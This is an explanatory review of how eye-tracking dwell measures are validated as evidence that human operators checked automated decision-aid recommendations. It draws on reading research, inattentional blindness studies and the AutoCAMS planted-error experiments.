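# Validating gaze-based measures of verification against error detection, recall and think-aloud data

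## What dwell on raw data is assumed to show

Researchers use gaze-based measures of verification, which record where a person looks, to judge whether that person checked an automated recommendation before acting on it. For example, a monitoring computer in a chemical plant might report a leak in a cooling line and recommend closing a valve. The control-room operator opens the page of flow readings, looks for about half a second at a figure that shows normal flow, and closes the valve. An eye tracker would record a look at the number that refutes the diagnosis, but it is harder to tell whether the operator checked the diagnosis. The operator may not have taken in the figure, may have taken it in without connecting it to the leak, or may have seen the conflict and decided to believe the computer.

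The computer in this example is an automated decision aid, a system that draws a conclusion from readings and presents it to a person who makes the final decision. The readings (or images, text or records in other lines of work) are the raw data, and verification means checking the recommendation against them before acting. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the name automation bias to people's tendency to let an aid's output replace their own search for information. Someone who follows a wrong recommendation, as the operator did, commits a commission error. An omission error is the failure to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. Something close to an omission error caused an Eastern Airlines L-1011 to crash in clear weather. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian,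 2017), the crew had fixed on a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

Such errors seem to depend on where attention goes. Gouraud and colleagues describe an early experiment by Raja Parasuraman and others, in which people without pilot training used a simple flight simulation. When participants monitored the engine instruments themselves, they caught over 70% of the faults. When automation monitored the engines while they steered and managed fuel, they caught far fewer of the faults that the automation missed. This drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. If over-reliance is partly due to attention going elsewhere, recording eye movements is an obvious way to study it.

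Researchers also have a practical reason to measure gaze. When the aid is right, a person who checked carefully and a person who checked nothing press the same button, and good aids are right nearly all the time, so decisions alone don't reveal most checks. Trust is also hard to measure. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a latent variable, which researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from questionnaires, behaviour or physiological signals. A questionnaire reduces trust to a single value and measures it only occasionally, whereas gaze can be recorded continuously without interrupting anyone. Several studies that Gouraud and colleagues review found that operators looked at raw data less often when automation did a job than when they did it themselves. Researchers usually infer that less looking means less checking, and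 that less checking means more trust. Both inferences can be wrong. An operator may look rarely because another task is pressing, or because the reading was fine a minute ago and changes slowly.

An eye tracker estimates many times a second where the eyes point. Software groups these estimates into fixations, which are pauses of typically a few tenths of a second when the eyes rest on one place and take in detail. The researcher marks areas of interest on the display, such as a box round the flow reading, and the software assigns each fixation to the box it falls in. Dwell time is the time the gaze spends inside a box. Mumaw and Billman explain in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that aviation studies typically report dwell as a percentage of task time averaged over pilots. For example, pilots might spend 30% of a flight looking at the primary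 flight display. Such a percentage doesn't show whether a given pilot looked at a reading before or after it changed.

### From reading to monitoring displays

The justification for inferring thought from dwell times comes from research on reading. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, gave people complete texts of about 150 words and measured how long each reader's gaze stayed on each word. They modelled that time as a weighted sum of the word's properties: its number of syllables, how common it is, whether it is new to the reader, and whether it ends a sentence. Each weight estimates how much time a property adds. To treat the result as a model of comprehension, they needed two assumptions, which they set out in 1980. The immediacy assumption is that readers interpret each word as soon as they reach it. The eye-mind assumption is that the eyes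 stay on a word for as long as the reader is processing it, and that the reader processes only that word. If both hold, the time a reader spends looking at a word equals the time spent processing it. *Real Reading Behavior*, by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, later used fixation records to constrain computer models of how people understand text.

In reading studies, the inference from dwell to processing depended a good deal on the task. A text presents its parts in a fixed order, nearly every word matters to the reader's purpose, and the words do not change during reading. On a monitoring display, an operator chooses where to look and has several reasons to look anywhere. The operator may look at the flow reading to check the diagnosis, or because it lies on the way to the valve control. An area of interest may also hold six values, only one of which bears on the recommendation.

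Verification also requires more processing than the eye-mind assumption covers. For Just and Carpenter, processing meant recognising a word and fitting it into the sentence. An operator who verifies a diagnosis has to read the figure, know what figure to expect if the diagnosis is right, and notice if the two disagree. An operator can do everything the assumption covers, including reading the digits correctly, and still miss that the figure contradicts the recommendation.

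Gaze duration is also hard to interpret because its meaning differs between the two settings. In the reading model, a long gaze indicates a word that took effort, such as a rare one. Researchers studying automation tend to take long dwell on raw data as a sign of thorough checking, but it can equally come from someone struggling to make sense of a gauge. Mumaw and Billman cite work suggesting that short fixations may be a mark of expertise, since skilled pilots extract what they need faster. *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements*, a paper on one of the main models of eye movements in reading, acknowledges that researchers have made very little effort to test whether the assumptions of such models hold for other tasks.

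### Where looking and processing come apart

People can attend to a place without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. Michael Posner's cueing experiments are the standard demonstration. Participants keep their eyes on the centre of a screen and respond when a target appears to the left or right. Shortly before the target appears, a cue flashes on one side. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* describes a version in which the cue is on the target's side in exactly half the trials, so it doesn't predict where the target will appear. People still respond faster when the target appears where the cue was, because their attention has moved there without their eyes. The paper adapts this version for radiologists by using chest X-rays as cues.

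Evidence from reading also fits awkwardly with the eye-mind assumption, even though the assumption was developed to explain reading. *Tracking the Mind During Reading* analysed the fixations of 222 people, each of whom read 144 sentences. How long a reader fixated a word depended on the length, frequency and predictability of that word and of the words before and after it. The paper concluded that readers mostly process several words at once.

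Dwell can undercount verification because of covert attention. Mumaw and Billman give the example of pilots who notice from the corner of the eye how fast the airspeed or altitude scale is moving. How much this matters depends on what the raw data look like. Sharp vision covers only a small region around the point of gaze, so people can hardly read a four-digit pressure in small type from the side, but they can notice a moving scale or a change of colour.

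The reverse case, looking at information without registering it, is a more serious problem for inferring checking from looking. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game, but that result alone does not show whether they had looked at the gorilla. *The effects of eye movements, age, and expertise on inattentional blindness* (Memmert, 2006) tracked children's eyes while they watched the video. Average dwell on the gorilla was about one second, both for the children who missed it and for those who saw it.

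In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of this and 13 other papers, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out that Drew and his co-workers asked three increasingly direct questions without specifying which answer counted as noticing. With 20 misses out of 24, a different rule would probably not change the result much.

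A gorilla is not much like a pressure reading, but radiologists also fail to report clinically relevant findings. Hults and colleagues describe a later study in which 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in seven chest scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass, which lay outside the region they were searching, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes.

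An objection to these experiments also applies to gaze measures. Because viewers of the basketball video move their eyes freely, *I can see clearly now* raises the possibility that some miss the gorilla because eye movements blur its image on the retina, rather than through inattention. A gaze that follows the ball across the gorilla might count as time on the gorilla, and Memmert's one second could include some of that time. This explanation fits less well for radiologists studying scans on a computer. It also does not fit easily with *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness despite trial-by-trial measures*, an experiment in which people rated after each trial how clearly they had seen an image while their main task drew attention elsewhere. On trials they gave the lowest visibility rating, their gaze rested on the image for an average of 1.37 seconds, and two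 exploratory experiments produced nearly the same figure. The participants had good reason to expect the question, so surprise cannot account for the result, although the experiment still relied on their own reports of not seeing the image.

Another objection is that people may see the object and forget it before anyone asks. The Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing* describes a relevant experiment by Emily Ward and Brian Scholl. About half of their observers missed an unexpected grey cross. On the last trial, after repeated questions about unexpected events, a black letter E crossed the screen, and the experimenters asked about it as soon as it had gone. Almost a third of those who had missed the cross also missed the E, so if they did see it, they would have had to forget it almost instantly.

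Forgetting could still explain some failures to report what was fixated. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* reports on drivers in a simulator who failed to report an approaching motorcycle at a junction on 16 occasions. On 11 of these, the driver had fixated the motorcycle for at least 60 milliseconds. The researchers paired each of these 11 cases with one in which the same driver looked at a motorcycle and did report it. They found no reliable difference in the number of fixations (1.09 against 1.36), average fixation duration or total gaze time, though with 11 pairs the comparison could have missed all but a large difference. As the title indicates, the drivers may have seen the motorcycle and then forgotten it, and the gaze record looks the same whether they forgot it or looked at it without noticing it.

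How much of this applies to verification depends partly on definitions. Hults and colleagues reserve the term inattentional blindness for cases in which the object is entirely unexpected, the main task can be done without noticing it, and the researcher measures noticing directly. An operator checking a diagnosis doesn't meet this definition, because looking for a contradiction is the task. Missing one would count as some other failure of awareness. They suspect that the mechanisms may differ, since standard measures of attentional ability predict performance when people divide their attention but hardly predict who notices an entirely unexpected object. The looser term "looked but failed to see" is more useful for judging a gaze measure, because it covers any case in which someone fixated the relevant information without becoming aware of it. Researchers have also reported such cases with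 automated aids.

People can also look at text without taking it in. Schad's dissertation on mindless reading starts from the common experience of finishing a passage with no idea what it said, although the eyes kept moving over the lines. In 2012, Schad, Antje Nuthmann and Ralf Engbert tested this by inserting errors into texts and asking readers to report them. Some errors were visible in the word itself, while others were noticeable only to someone following the meaning. Under conditions that encourage mind wandering, readers were more likely to overlook the errors of meaning. Gouraud and colleagues report that people spent 40% of the time mind wandering in this work, and between 24% and 60% across the studies they list, and they note that comprehension fell during the episodes. A numerical reading that contradicts a diagnosis resembles an error of meaning, because the digits look normal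 and only someone with the diagnosis in mind would notice the conflict.

Automation seems to make mind wandering more likely. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had pilots fly the approach to an airport in a simulator and asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. As Gouraud and colleagues summarise the results, pilots drifted to unrelated matters more when the level of automation was high and they had no need to interact with the system. They did not use the spare capacity to plan ahead. But Mumaw and Billman conclude from the same research that pilots can hold off mind wandering when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. A single check in response to an alarm is such a period, so dwell is probably a worse guide to processing during a long, uneventful watch than in the seconds after an aid has signalled a fault.

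Last, a person may see a reading clearly and not grasp what it implies. Hults and colleagues discuss a simulation in which 40 nursing students monitored a patient going into hypovolaemic shock, a dangerous loss of blood and fluid that shows in the vital signs. The original researchers had treated fixation on the vital signs as noticing. Hults and colleagues instead counted the students who fixated the relevant part of the display for at least 200 milliseconds but did nothing about the problem, and found 26. Some of these students may not have taken in the numbers, and others may have read them correctly without recognising shock or without knowing what to do about it. The eye movements don't show which explanation applies to which student. Airline pilots have also fixated a wrong autopilot mode without correcting it.

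### The case for the assumption

Gaze is still informative because the eyes do not readily move without attention, even though attention can move without them. In *Saccade target selection and object recognition* (1996), Heiner Deubel and Werner Schneider had people prepare an eye movement to one position in a row of characters. Just before the eyes moved, they briefly showed either an E or its mirror image somewhere in the row. People could identify the character when it appeared where they were about to look, and did much worse when it appeared even one position away. In ordinary viewing, then, attention reaches a place slightly before the gaze does. Mumaw and Billman likewise expect that a pilot who notices something meaningful in peripheral vision will usually turn to look at it, which brings gaze and attention back to the same place.

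In reading, fixation times track mental work. *Going Deep and Far* summarises evidence that people fixate short and common words more briefly, and stay longer on a word that is surprising in its context. The effect of surprise is encouraging for studies of verification, since a measurement that contradicts a diagnosis ought to surprise a person who is really checking. There is also some evidence outside reading that what people notice affects where they look next. In *Blinded by magic*, people watched a conjuring trick in which a coin moves from under one napkin to another in full view. Those who detected the move looked at the second napkin 2.19 seconds sooner afterwards than those who did not.

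Gaze also predicts comprehension of longer texts. *What eye movements reveal about later comprehension of long connected texts* drew on three studies with 104, 130 and 147 readers, who answered questions roughly half an hour after reading several thousand words. Statistical models that used only general features of eye movements predicted the comprehension scores of readers whose data had not been used to fit them, with correlations of 0.38, 0.36 and 0.37. These correlations explain between 13% and 15% of the variation in scores. The relationship could support comparisons between groups, but it is far too weak to show whether a particular person understood what they were looking at in a particular moment. Readers who understood more also made more fixations and shorter ones, which is hard to reconcile with any rule that longer dwell means better processing.

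The failures described earlier also come from experiments designed to produce them. The result for 20 of the 24 radiologists shows that experts can look at a large object without seeing it during a demanding task. Casual readers sometimes mistake this result for the rate at which professionals look without seeing. How often it happens when someone opens a reading to check a recommendation is a separate empirical question, and the answer will presumably vary with the display and the person.

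The evidence supports firmer conclusions from the absence of a fixation than from its presence. If an operator never fixated a small printed value and had no other source for it, a researcher can be fairly confident that the operator did not use it. Mumaw and Billman accept this inference, with a reservation about peripheral vision. A fixation shows that the operator had the opportunity to process the value, but evidence from outside the gaze record is needed to show that they did.

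### What validation means

Validating a gaze measure of verification means testing it against a criterion, an independent measure of whether the person processed the raw data. No criterion is perfect, because nobody can directly observe what a person took in. Mumaw and Billman suggest that appropriate control actions may be the gold standard, since a pilot who corrects a wrong setting has presumably seen it, understood it and known what to do. But they would still ask whether the pilot really understood, and a pilot who does nothing may have failed at any of several points. The other measures they list also have problems. Questioning pilots after a scenario adds a demand on memory. Asking them to call out what they notice can give them an extra task and a reason to monitor more closely than they otherwise would.

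In 1956 the psychologists Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen proposed a way of working with imperfect measures called converging operations, in which a researcher combines procedures chosen so that an explanation that could account for one result cannot also account for the others. Applied to verification, this means comparing dwell with whether people catch an error planted in the aid's output, what they can recall of the raw data, and what they say they were thinking. Someone who noticed a planted error might not report it because they were too timid to contradict the machine, but they would still be able to recall the reading. Someone who used a value correctly and then forgot it would fail the recall question but would have caught the error.

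Agreement between two measures is weak evidence when the same error can affect both. If the researcher asks the operator at the chemical plant whether they checked the flow reading, the operator may remember opening the page and looking at the number, and honestly answer yes. Dwell and self-report then agree, but both rest on the same half-second look. The researcher could instead ask what the reading was, or see whether the operator rejects the diagnosis when the flow is normal, since looking at the number without taking it in would not be enough to do either.

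## Specifying what a complete check requires

Before testing whether dwell time shows that an operator checked a recommendation, a researcher must define what counts as checking it. Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Eye Tracking for Measurement and Evaluation in Human Factors Studies*, describe construct validity as how accurately a measure represents the aspect of performance it is meant to measure. Their table of gaze measures for nuclear control rooms associates longer dwell times and more fixations on an area of interest with visual attention, and longer single fixations with workload, but none of them with verification.

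### From exposure to action

Five things have to happen for the operator at the chemical plant to reject the false diagnosis of a leak. The flow reading has to be on the screen and legible (exposure). The operator then has to look at it (fixation), take in the number (awareness), realise that normal flow is inconsistent with a leak (understanding) and leave the valve open (action). Mumaw and Billman use a similar chain to find where a pilot's performance broke down. Their chain has an extra step between understanding and action, called projection, in which the pilot anticipates what the aircraft will do next. Projection matters less when the only question is whether a diagnosis fits the present readings.

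Each link needs different evidence. A log of what the display showed establishes exposure, and an eye tracker establishes fixation, within its margin of error. To test awareness, a researcher can hide the display for a moment and ask for the value. To test understanding, the researcher needs to ask a further question. Mumaw and Billman give the example of HOLD, a mode in which an airliner's autothrottle stops managing airspeed. A pilot may read the word on the display without knowing what the mode does. For the same reason, the study in which airline pilots fixated a wrong autopilot mode also included questions about how each mode behaves.

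Processing covers awareness and understanding, the two links between what a gaze measure records and what the operator does. A record of the controls shows what the operator did, but the right action is good evidence for the earlier links only if the operator could not have reached it by simply accepting the aid's advice.

### The AutoCAMS task

The AutoCAMS simulation shows how researchers can define a check precisely. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used version 2.0 in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, which reports two experiments with 56 and 88 engineering students. AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a space capsule, which keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within target ranges. The system runs by itself until one of nine faults occurs in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a blocked valve, a leaking valve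 or a defective sensor. An alarm then comes on, and the participant must identify the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the participant ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stays red.

An aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. One version does only this, another adds a list of actions, and the most automated version carries out the actions once the participant confirms them. The experimenters told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

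Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. These extra tasks make the simulation a fairer test of checking. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency, or insufficient monitoring of automation, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

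The raw data in AutoCAMS are tank levels, flow rates and a history graph for each subsystem. The display hides them until the participant clicks on the tank, flow meter or graph, and hides them again after ten seconds. All the AutoCAMS measures of checking therefore come from mouse clicks, not eye movements.

### Deriving the necessary information

Manzey and colleagues distinguished between relevant parameters, which are useful in principle for checking a given diagnosis, and necessary parameters, the subset needed to decide whether it is correct. They identified both through a task analysis of what an ideal operator would look at for each fault. The simplest faults had two necessary parameters and those of medium complexity had three or four. The hardest had two, but the participant also had to intervene in the system twice to decide between two possible diagnoses.

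This kind of task analysis starts with the faults that an operator could mistake for one another. In an invented example, much simpler than AutoCAMS, the cabin oxygen reading is low and only three faults could be the cause.

| Fault | Cabin oxygen reading | Oxygen tank level | Flow into the cabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking valve | Low | Falling fast | Below normal |
| Blocked valve | Low | Hardly falling | Below normal |
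| Sensor that reads too low | Low | Falling fast | Above normal |

The researcher has to work out what information the operator needs separately for each recommendation that the aid can make. If the aid reports a leak, the operator needs the tank level to rule out a blockage and the flow to rule out a defective sensor, which would make the system pump in oxygen that the cabin doesn't need. If the aid reports a blockage, the tank level alone is enough. The cabin oxygen reading confirms that something is wrong, but it is low in all three cases and so can't distinguish between them.

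Confirming a diagnosis can also take more information than refuting it. An operator who opens the tank level first and finds that it is hardly falling can reject the leak after seeing only half the information needed to confirm it. An incomplete check is therefore mainly a concern when the operator then accepts the recommendation.

A participant may look at every required reading and still not finish verifying the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues note that similar faults in AutoCAMS differ in the relation between two parameters, so a participant has to compare the values as well as open them. The hardest faults also require interventions. An eye tracker would show a complete check once the participant had fixated both readings, whether or not they had compared the values or carried out the interventions. Participants with the most automated version of AFIRA tended to look at the readings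 and skip the interventions.

A researcher can test the task analysis before using it. Trained people who see only the readings it lists as necessary should tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, and should start making mistakes when the researcher removes one of those readings.

### The AutoCAMS measures

Manzey and colleagues derived four measures from this analysis. Verification time runs from the alarm to the first repair order, whether or not the order is correct. The shares of relevant and necessary parameters sampled are based on what the participant opened in that interval. For the hardest faults, the necessary share also includes interventions. Time per parameter is the time spent for each parameter opened.

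Verification time is the easiest measure to record but the hardest to interpret, because it includes time spent reading the diagnosis, dealing with the extra tasks and hesitating. A participant can therefore have a long verification time without opening any raw data. The two shares can also give different impressions of the same behaviour. In the first experiment, the relevant share fell over the session while the necessary share held steady. Someone who looked only at the relevant share might have concluded that participants were becoming careless, when they had mostly stopped opening readings they didn't need.

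Of the four measures, the necessary share comes closest to measuring complete checking, but its average can hide how many checks were complete. Suppose an aid makes eight recommendations, each with four necessary parameters. One participant opens three of the four parameters every time. Another opens all four for six recommendations and none for the other two. Both score 75%, but the first never makes a complete check and the second makes six. Researchers making claims about complete checks should therefore count them directly.

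In an earlier AutoCAMS experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey also measured monitoring when there was no alarm. They counted clicks on raw data per minute during the 120 seconds before each fault, and scored the checking of diagnoses separately. Total dwell over a whole session combines monitoring and checking, which protect against different errors. People who stop monitoring between alarms risk an omission error if the aid misses a fault, while people who don't check a diagnosis risk a commission error if it is wrong.

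### What clicks and eye movements can establish

A click log records which value a participant asked to see and when. Because AutoCAMS hides the values until they are clicked, a participant who didn't click on the tank level between the alarm and the repair order can't have read it in that time, even with peripheral vision, though they could have remembered it from an earlier look. A click is also always deliberate, while a glance may not be.

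A click establishes only that the value was displayed. For the next ten seconds the participant may be reading it, entering the carbon dioxide level or looking at AFIRA's message, and the log would be the same. Manzey and colleagues interpret some commission errors as cases where participants looked at contradictory values without seeing them, but the log records only that these participants opened the values, so some of them may never have looked.

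An eye tracker can show whether the eyes reached the value and how long they stayed, but it shows less reliably which value they reached. The glasses that Kovesdi and colleagues used were accurate to half a degree of visual angle, which is about 5 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away and nearly 2 centimetres on a panel two metres away. Operators in a control room walk about, so this margin changes during a trial. The areas of interest in that study were whole monitors, and on average only 0.2% of dwell fell outside the relevant parts of the control board. This is good accuracy for telling which monitor someone was looking at, but it doesn't show that the glasses could separate two readings on the same monitor.

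The same limit applies to *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, a flight-simulator study by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues. They recorded the gaze of 19 airline first officers while the captain, who was working with the researchers, made scripted errors. In one scenario, the captain asked for a flap setting at about 190 knots, above the 170-knot limit for that setting. To catch the error, the first officer needed the airspeed, which appears on a strip of the primary flight display. The researchers had not calibrated the eye tracker for each pilot, so they treated the whole display as one area of interest. Dwell on that area doesn't establish that the pilot fixated the airspeed, because the pilot could have been reading the altitude.

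Hiding values also changes the behaviour under study. Clicking takes more effort than glancing, so people who have to click probably open fewer values and revisit them less often than they would on an open display. A gaze-contingent display, which uncovers each value only while the person is looking at it, is a compromise. It removes the effort of clicking, but it still prevents people from noticing changes in peripheral vision and depends on accurate tracking.

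### Choosing a gaze measure and a time window

The simplest gaze measure is whether the operator fixated the raw data at all. It supports very little when applied to the raw data as a whole, because one look at an irrelevant gauge would count. It is more informative when applied to a single necessary reading, where a fixation supports the claim that the operator had an opportunity to process it.

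Coverage is the fraction of a recommendation's necessary readings that the operator fixated. A coverage of 1 is a complete check if no interventions are needed. It supports the claim that the operator had an opportunity to process all the information needed to settle the question. A lower value supports the stronger claim that an operator who accepted the recommendation had not fully verified it, unless they already knew the readings they did not fixate.

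Total dwell shows how long people looked at the raw data, which can be useful for comparing groups or display designs, but it does not show where in the data they looked. Suppose the aid in the invented example reports a leaking valve when the valve is blocked, and an eye tracker records two operators from the alarm to the repair order.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen tank level (necessary) | 0 s | 1.5 s |
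| Flow into the cabin (necessary) | 6.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Cabin oxygen reading (relevant) | 5.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Other raw data | 3.0 s | 0 s |
| Total dwell on raw data | 14.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Time from alarm to repair order | 20 s | 10 s |
| Percent dwell on raw data | 70% | 40% |
| Coverage | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Operator A spent three and a half times as long on the raw data as operator B and had a higher percent dwell. But the low flow and low cabin oxygen readings A studied are as consistent with a leak as with a blockage. Only the tank level contradicts the diagnosis, and A never looked at it. Operator B fixated everything necessary in four seconds, though showing whether B processed it would require a criterion.

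Percent dwell supports a claim about how someone divided their time between displays. It adjusts for trials of different lengths, but it doesn't show how long anyone looked. In one scenario that Zaal and colleagues analysed, two pilots had a dwell of 100% on the flight management system, a computer for planning and managing the route. The researchers note that the periods they measured for these pilots may have been short.

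To link looking to a particular recommendation, the researcher can count only dwell time within a window after an event. The window can sensibly open when the recommendation appears and close when the operator acts on it, as in AutoCAMS, because looks after the decision can't have informed it. For a change without an alarm, such as an autopilot switching modes, the window should open when the change becomes visible. Dwell time in this window supports the claim that the operator attended to the raw data while deciding, and measuring coverage in the same window shows whether they attended to the right data.

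A window that ends when the operator acts is longer for people who hesitate, which can distort comparisons. In the flap scenario, Zaal and colleagues measured from the captain's request until the participant moved the flap handle. Participants who made the error moved it almost immediately, and some of them had gaps close to zero between looks at the main displays. Such short gaps would normally suggest very frequent monitoring, but here they reflected how little time there was to look away. Reporting each window's length alongside the gaze measure makes such cases visible. Adding a fixed window, such as the first five seconds after the request, gives everyone the same time to look, though it may extend past the decision of someone who acts quickly.

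Time since last look indicates how out of date the operator's information could be. Mumaw and Billman call it neglect latency when they measure it between successive looks. The acceptable gap depends on how fast the reading changes, and they note that it varies with the phase of flight. The measure also supplements coverage. If an operator skipped the tank level after the alarm but had read it five seconds earlier, they may still have known it. If they last read it ten minutes earlier, before the fault began, the remembered value would not help them check the diagnosis.

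Before finding out who caught the errors, the researcher should choose the measure, the areas of interest, the window and the minimum duration for a fixation to count as a look. Six measures, four windows and three minimum durations give 72 combinations. Even if gaze had no relation to processing, testing each combination at the usual 5% level would produce three or four significant results on average.

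## Testing gaze against planted errors

In a planted-error test, the experimenter makes the aid give a wrong recommendation that the raw data contradict, records where each participant looks before deciding, and checks who follows the advice. Suppose the leak reported at the chemical plant had been a planted error. The operator looked at a flow reading that ruled out a leak but still closed the valve, as someone who never opened the page with that reading would have done. If the operator was willing to overrule the aid, then they looked at the reading without processing it effectively.

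That condition matters, because people can follow or reject a wrong recommendation for several reasons.

| | Rejected the wrong recommendation | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete check | Noticed the contradiction, or distrusted the aid anyway | Did not take in the data, did not understand them, or noticed the contradiction and deferred to the aid |
| Incomplete check | Found the contradiction in the part they looked at, or distrusted the aid anyway | Probably never looked at the data that contradicted the aid |

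There is reason to doubt a gaze measure only if many people make a complete check and still follow the error. People who follow it after an incomplete check are behaving as the measure predicts. A researcher who reports only the total number of errors has therefore not tested the measure.

A participant who distrusts the aid and rejects everything will catch every planted error without looking at any data, so the researcher also has to know how often each participant rejects correct recommendations. The AutoCAMS task partly guards against this problem, because a participant who rejects a diagnosis still has to find the right repair for one of nine possible faults. In a task where the only choices are to accept or reject, a participant who answers at random will catch about half the errors.

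### Choosing the error

The raw data must show whether the recommendation is wrong, preferably through a single known reading. In the invented oxygen example, the tank level reveals the error when the aid reports a leak but the valve is blocked, and the flow reveals it when the sensor is defective. The researcher then knows which fixation to look for. Giving half the participants one error and half the other would show whether the result depends on how easy a particular reading is to see.

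The size of the contradiction also matters. Participants may reject an absurd recommendation without consulting any data. If the reading is only slightly off, a participant may read it correctly and reasonably attribute the difference to noise. The researcher would then record a difference of judgement as a failure to check.

A control group without the aid shows whether people can find the fault at all. It should have the same training, competing tasks and fault as the aided group, but should work out the answer from the raw data. Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, shows why this group is worth including. Sixty people landed a simulated aircraft with full automation, partial automation or none while a truck stood on the runway. Participants with partial automation were the least likely to miss the truck, while those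 with full automation did not differ reliably from those flying manually. Without the manual group, a reader could easily have blamed the automation for every miss in the fully automated condition.

The researcher also has to choose whether to plant an error in what the aid reports or in what it leaves out. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Participants overlooked the automation's misses, where it failed to report something, about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A study of verification should normally plant a false alarm or a wrong diagnosis, because planting misses would instead test gaze as a measure of monitoring between alarms.

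### Timing and repetition

Experimenters usually plant the error late, after a run of correct recommendations, because in ordinary use people meet an aid's mistakes after they have got used to it being right. However, in their second AutoCAMS experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared people who had seen 5 correct diagnoses before the error with people who had seen 20, and found no reliable difference in how many followed the wrong diagnosis. An earlier failure had a larger effect. Of the 44 participants who had never seen the aid fail, 9 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

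This makes the test hard to repeat. Participants who notice the first planted error know that the experimenter plants errors, and they check accordingly. Those who miss it may become less careful. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) gave 73 people a system that failed only twice in 40 minutes. Participants' trust fell when they detected a failure and rose when they didn't, presumably because an unnoticed failure looks like another success. By the second error, participants would therefore no longer be comparable, because some would have been warned and others reassured, without the experimenter assigning them to either group.

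The first planted error gives the best evidence about people who are not expecting one. Kennedy's participants met the obstructed runway more than once, but she analysed only their first encounter. Analysing only the first error yields a single yes or no per person, so the study needs many people. Repeated errors produce more data, but they show how gaze relates to detection in people who know that failures will come. This suits studies of people whose job is to watch for failures. A researcher who repeats errors can still report the first one separately.

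### Recording detection

A corrective action, such as ordering a different repair, is strong evidence that someone caught the error, and it shows when they did. Asking people at the end of the session what they noticed is easier, but they may forget, as the drivers in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* may have done. The researcher will then count some forgotten detections as misses, and the gaze measure will seem less accurate than it is.

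Spontaneous comments are easy to collect and do not alert participants to the test, but a participant who says nothing may still have noticed the error. Dill and Young relied on what airline crews said aloud in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, which limits how far their results can be trusted.

The researcher also needs to set a deadline for detection in advance. A pilot who notices an intruding aircraft only once it is visible on the runway has detected it, but not by checking the display. Without a deadline, an analyst can classify late detections in whichever way makes the gaze measure look better.

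### Wrong decisions after complete checks

Manzey and colleagues' first experiment met most of these requirements. Fourteen of the 56 students worked without an aid throughout, and 14 used each of the three versions of AFIRA. On the first day, all the students learned to diagnose every fault and passed a test. The second day had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone diagnosed faults by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, the aid gave each of the 42 aided students 18 correct diagnoses. It then misdiagnosed a nineteenth fault.

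Of the 14 unaided participants, 13 identified the nineteenth fault correctly. Of the 42 aided participants, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. At the unaided group's error rate, about 3 of the 42 would have misidentified the fault. The version of the aid made no reliable difference. Of the 18, 6 had the version that gave only a diagnosis, 7 had the version that also listed actions, and 5 had the version that carried out the actions for them.

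With only 14 people in the control group, one failure is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a third, so the fault may have been harder to diagnose than it appears. Lost skill is not a promising explanation, even though the aided participants had gone three blocks without diagnosing anything by hand. Their share of correct diagnoses in the last block, without the aid, was not reliably different from their share in the first.

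Of the 18 participants who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong, and 7 had not. Participants who caught the error and those who followed it did not differ reliably in the share of necessary information they opened.

With only 18 errors, the share that followed a complete check could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 83%. Estimating it to within 15 percentage points would take about 43 errors. A study would need about 100 aided participants to get that many at this error rate, and over 200 if only a fifth of them follow the planted error. The 11 in 18 is also a share of errors, not the rate at which complete checks fail. That rate also depends on how many of the people who caught the error had made complete checks.

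The log records clicks, so it shows which readings were opened but not which were fixated. With eye-tracking data, some of the 11 might have fallen into the group with incomplete checks, and coverage might then have predicted the errors better. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about fixated readings than about opened ones.

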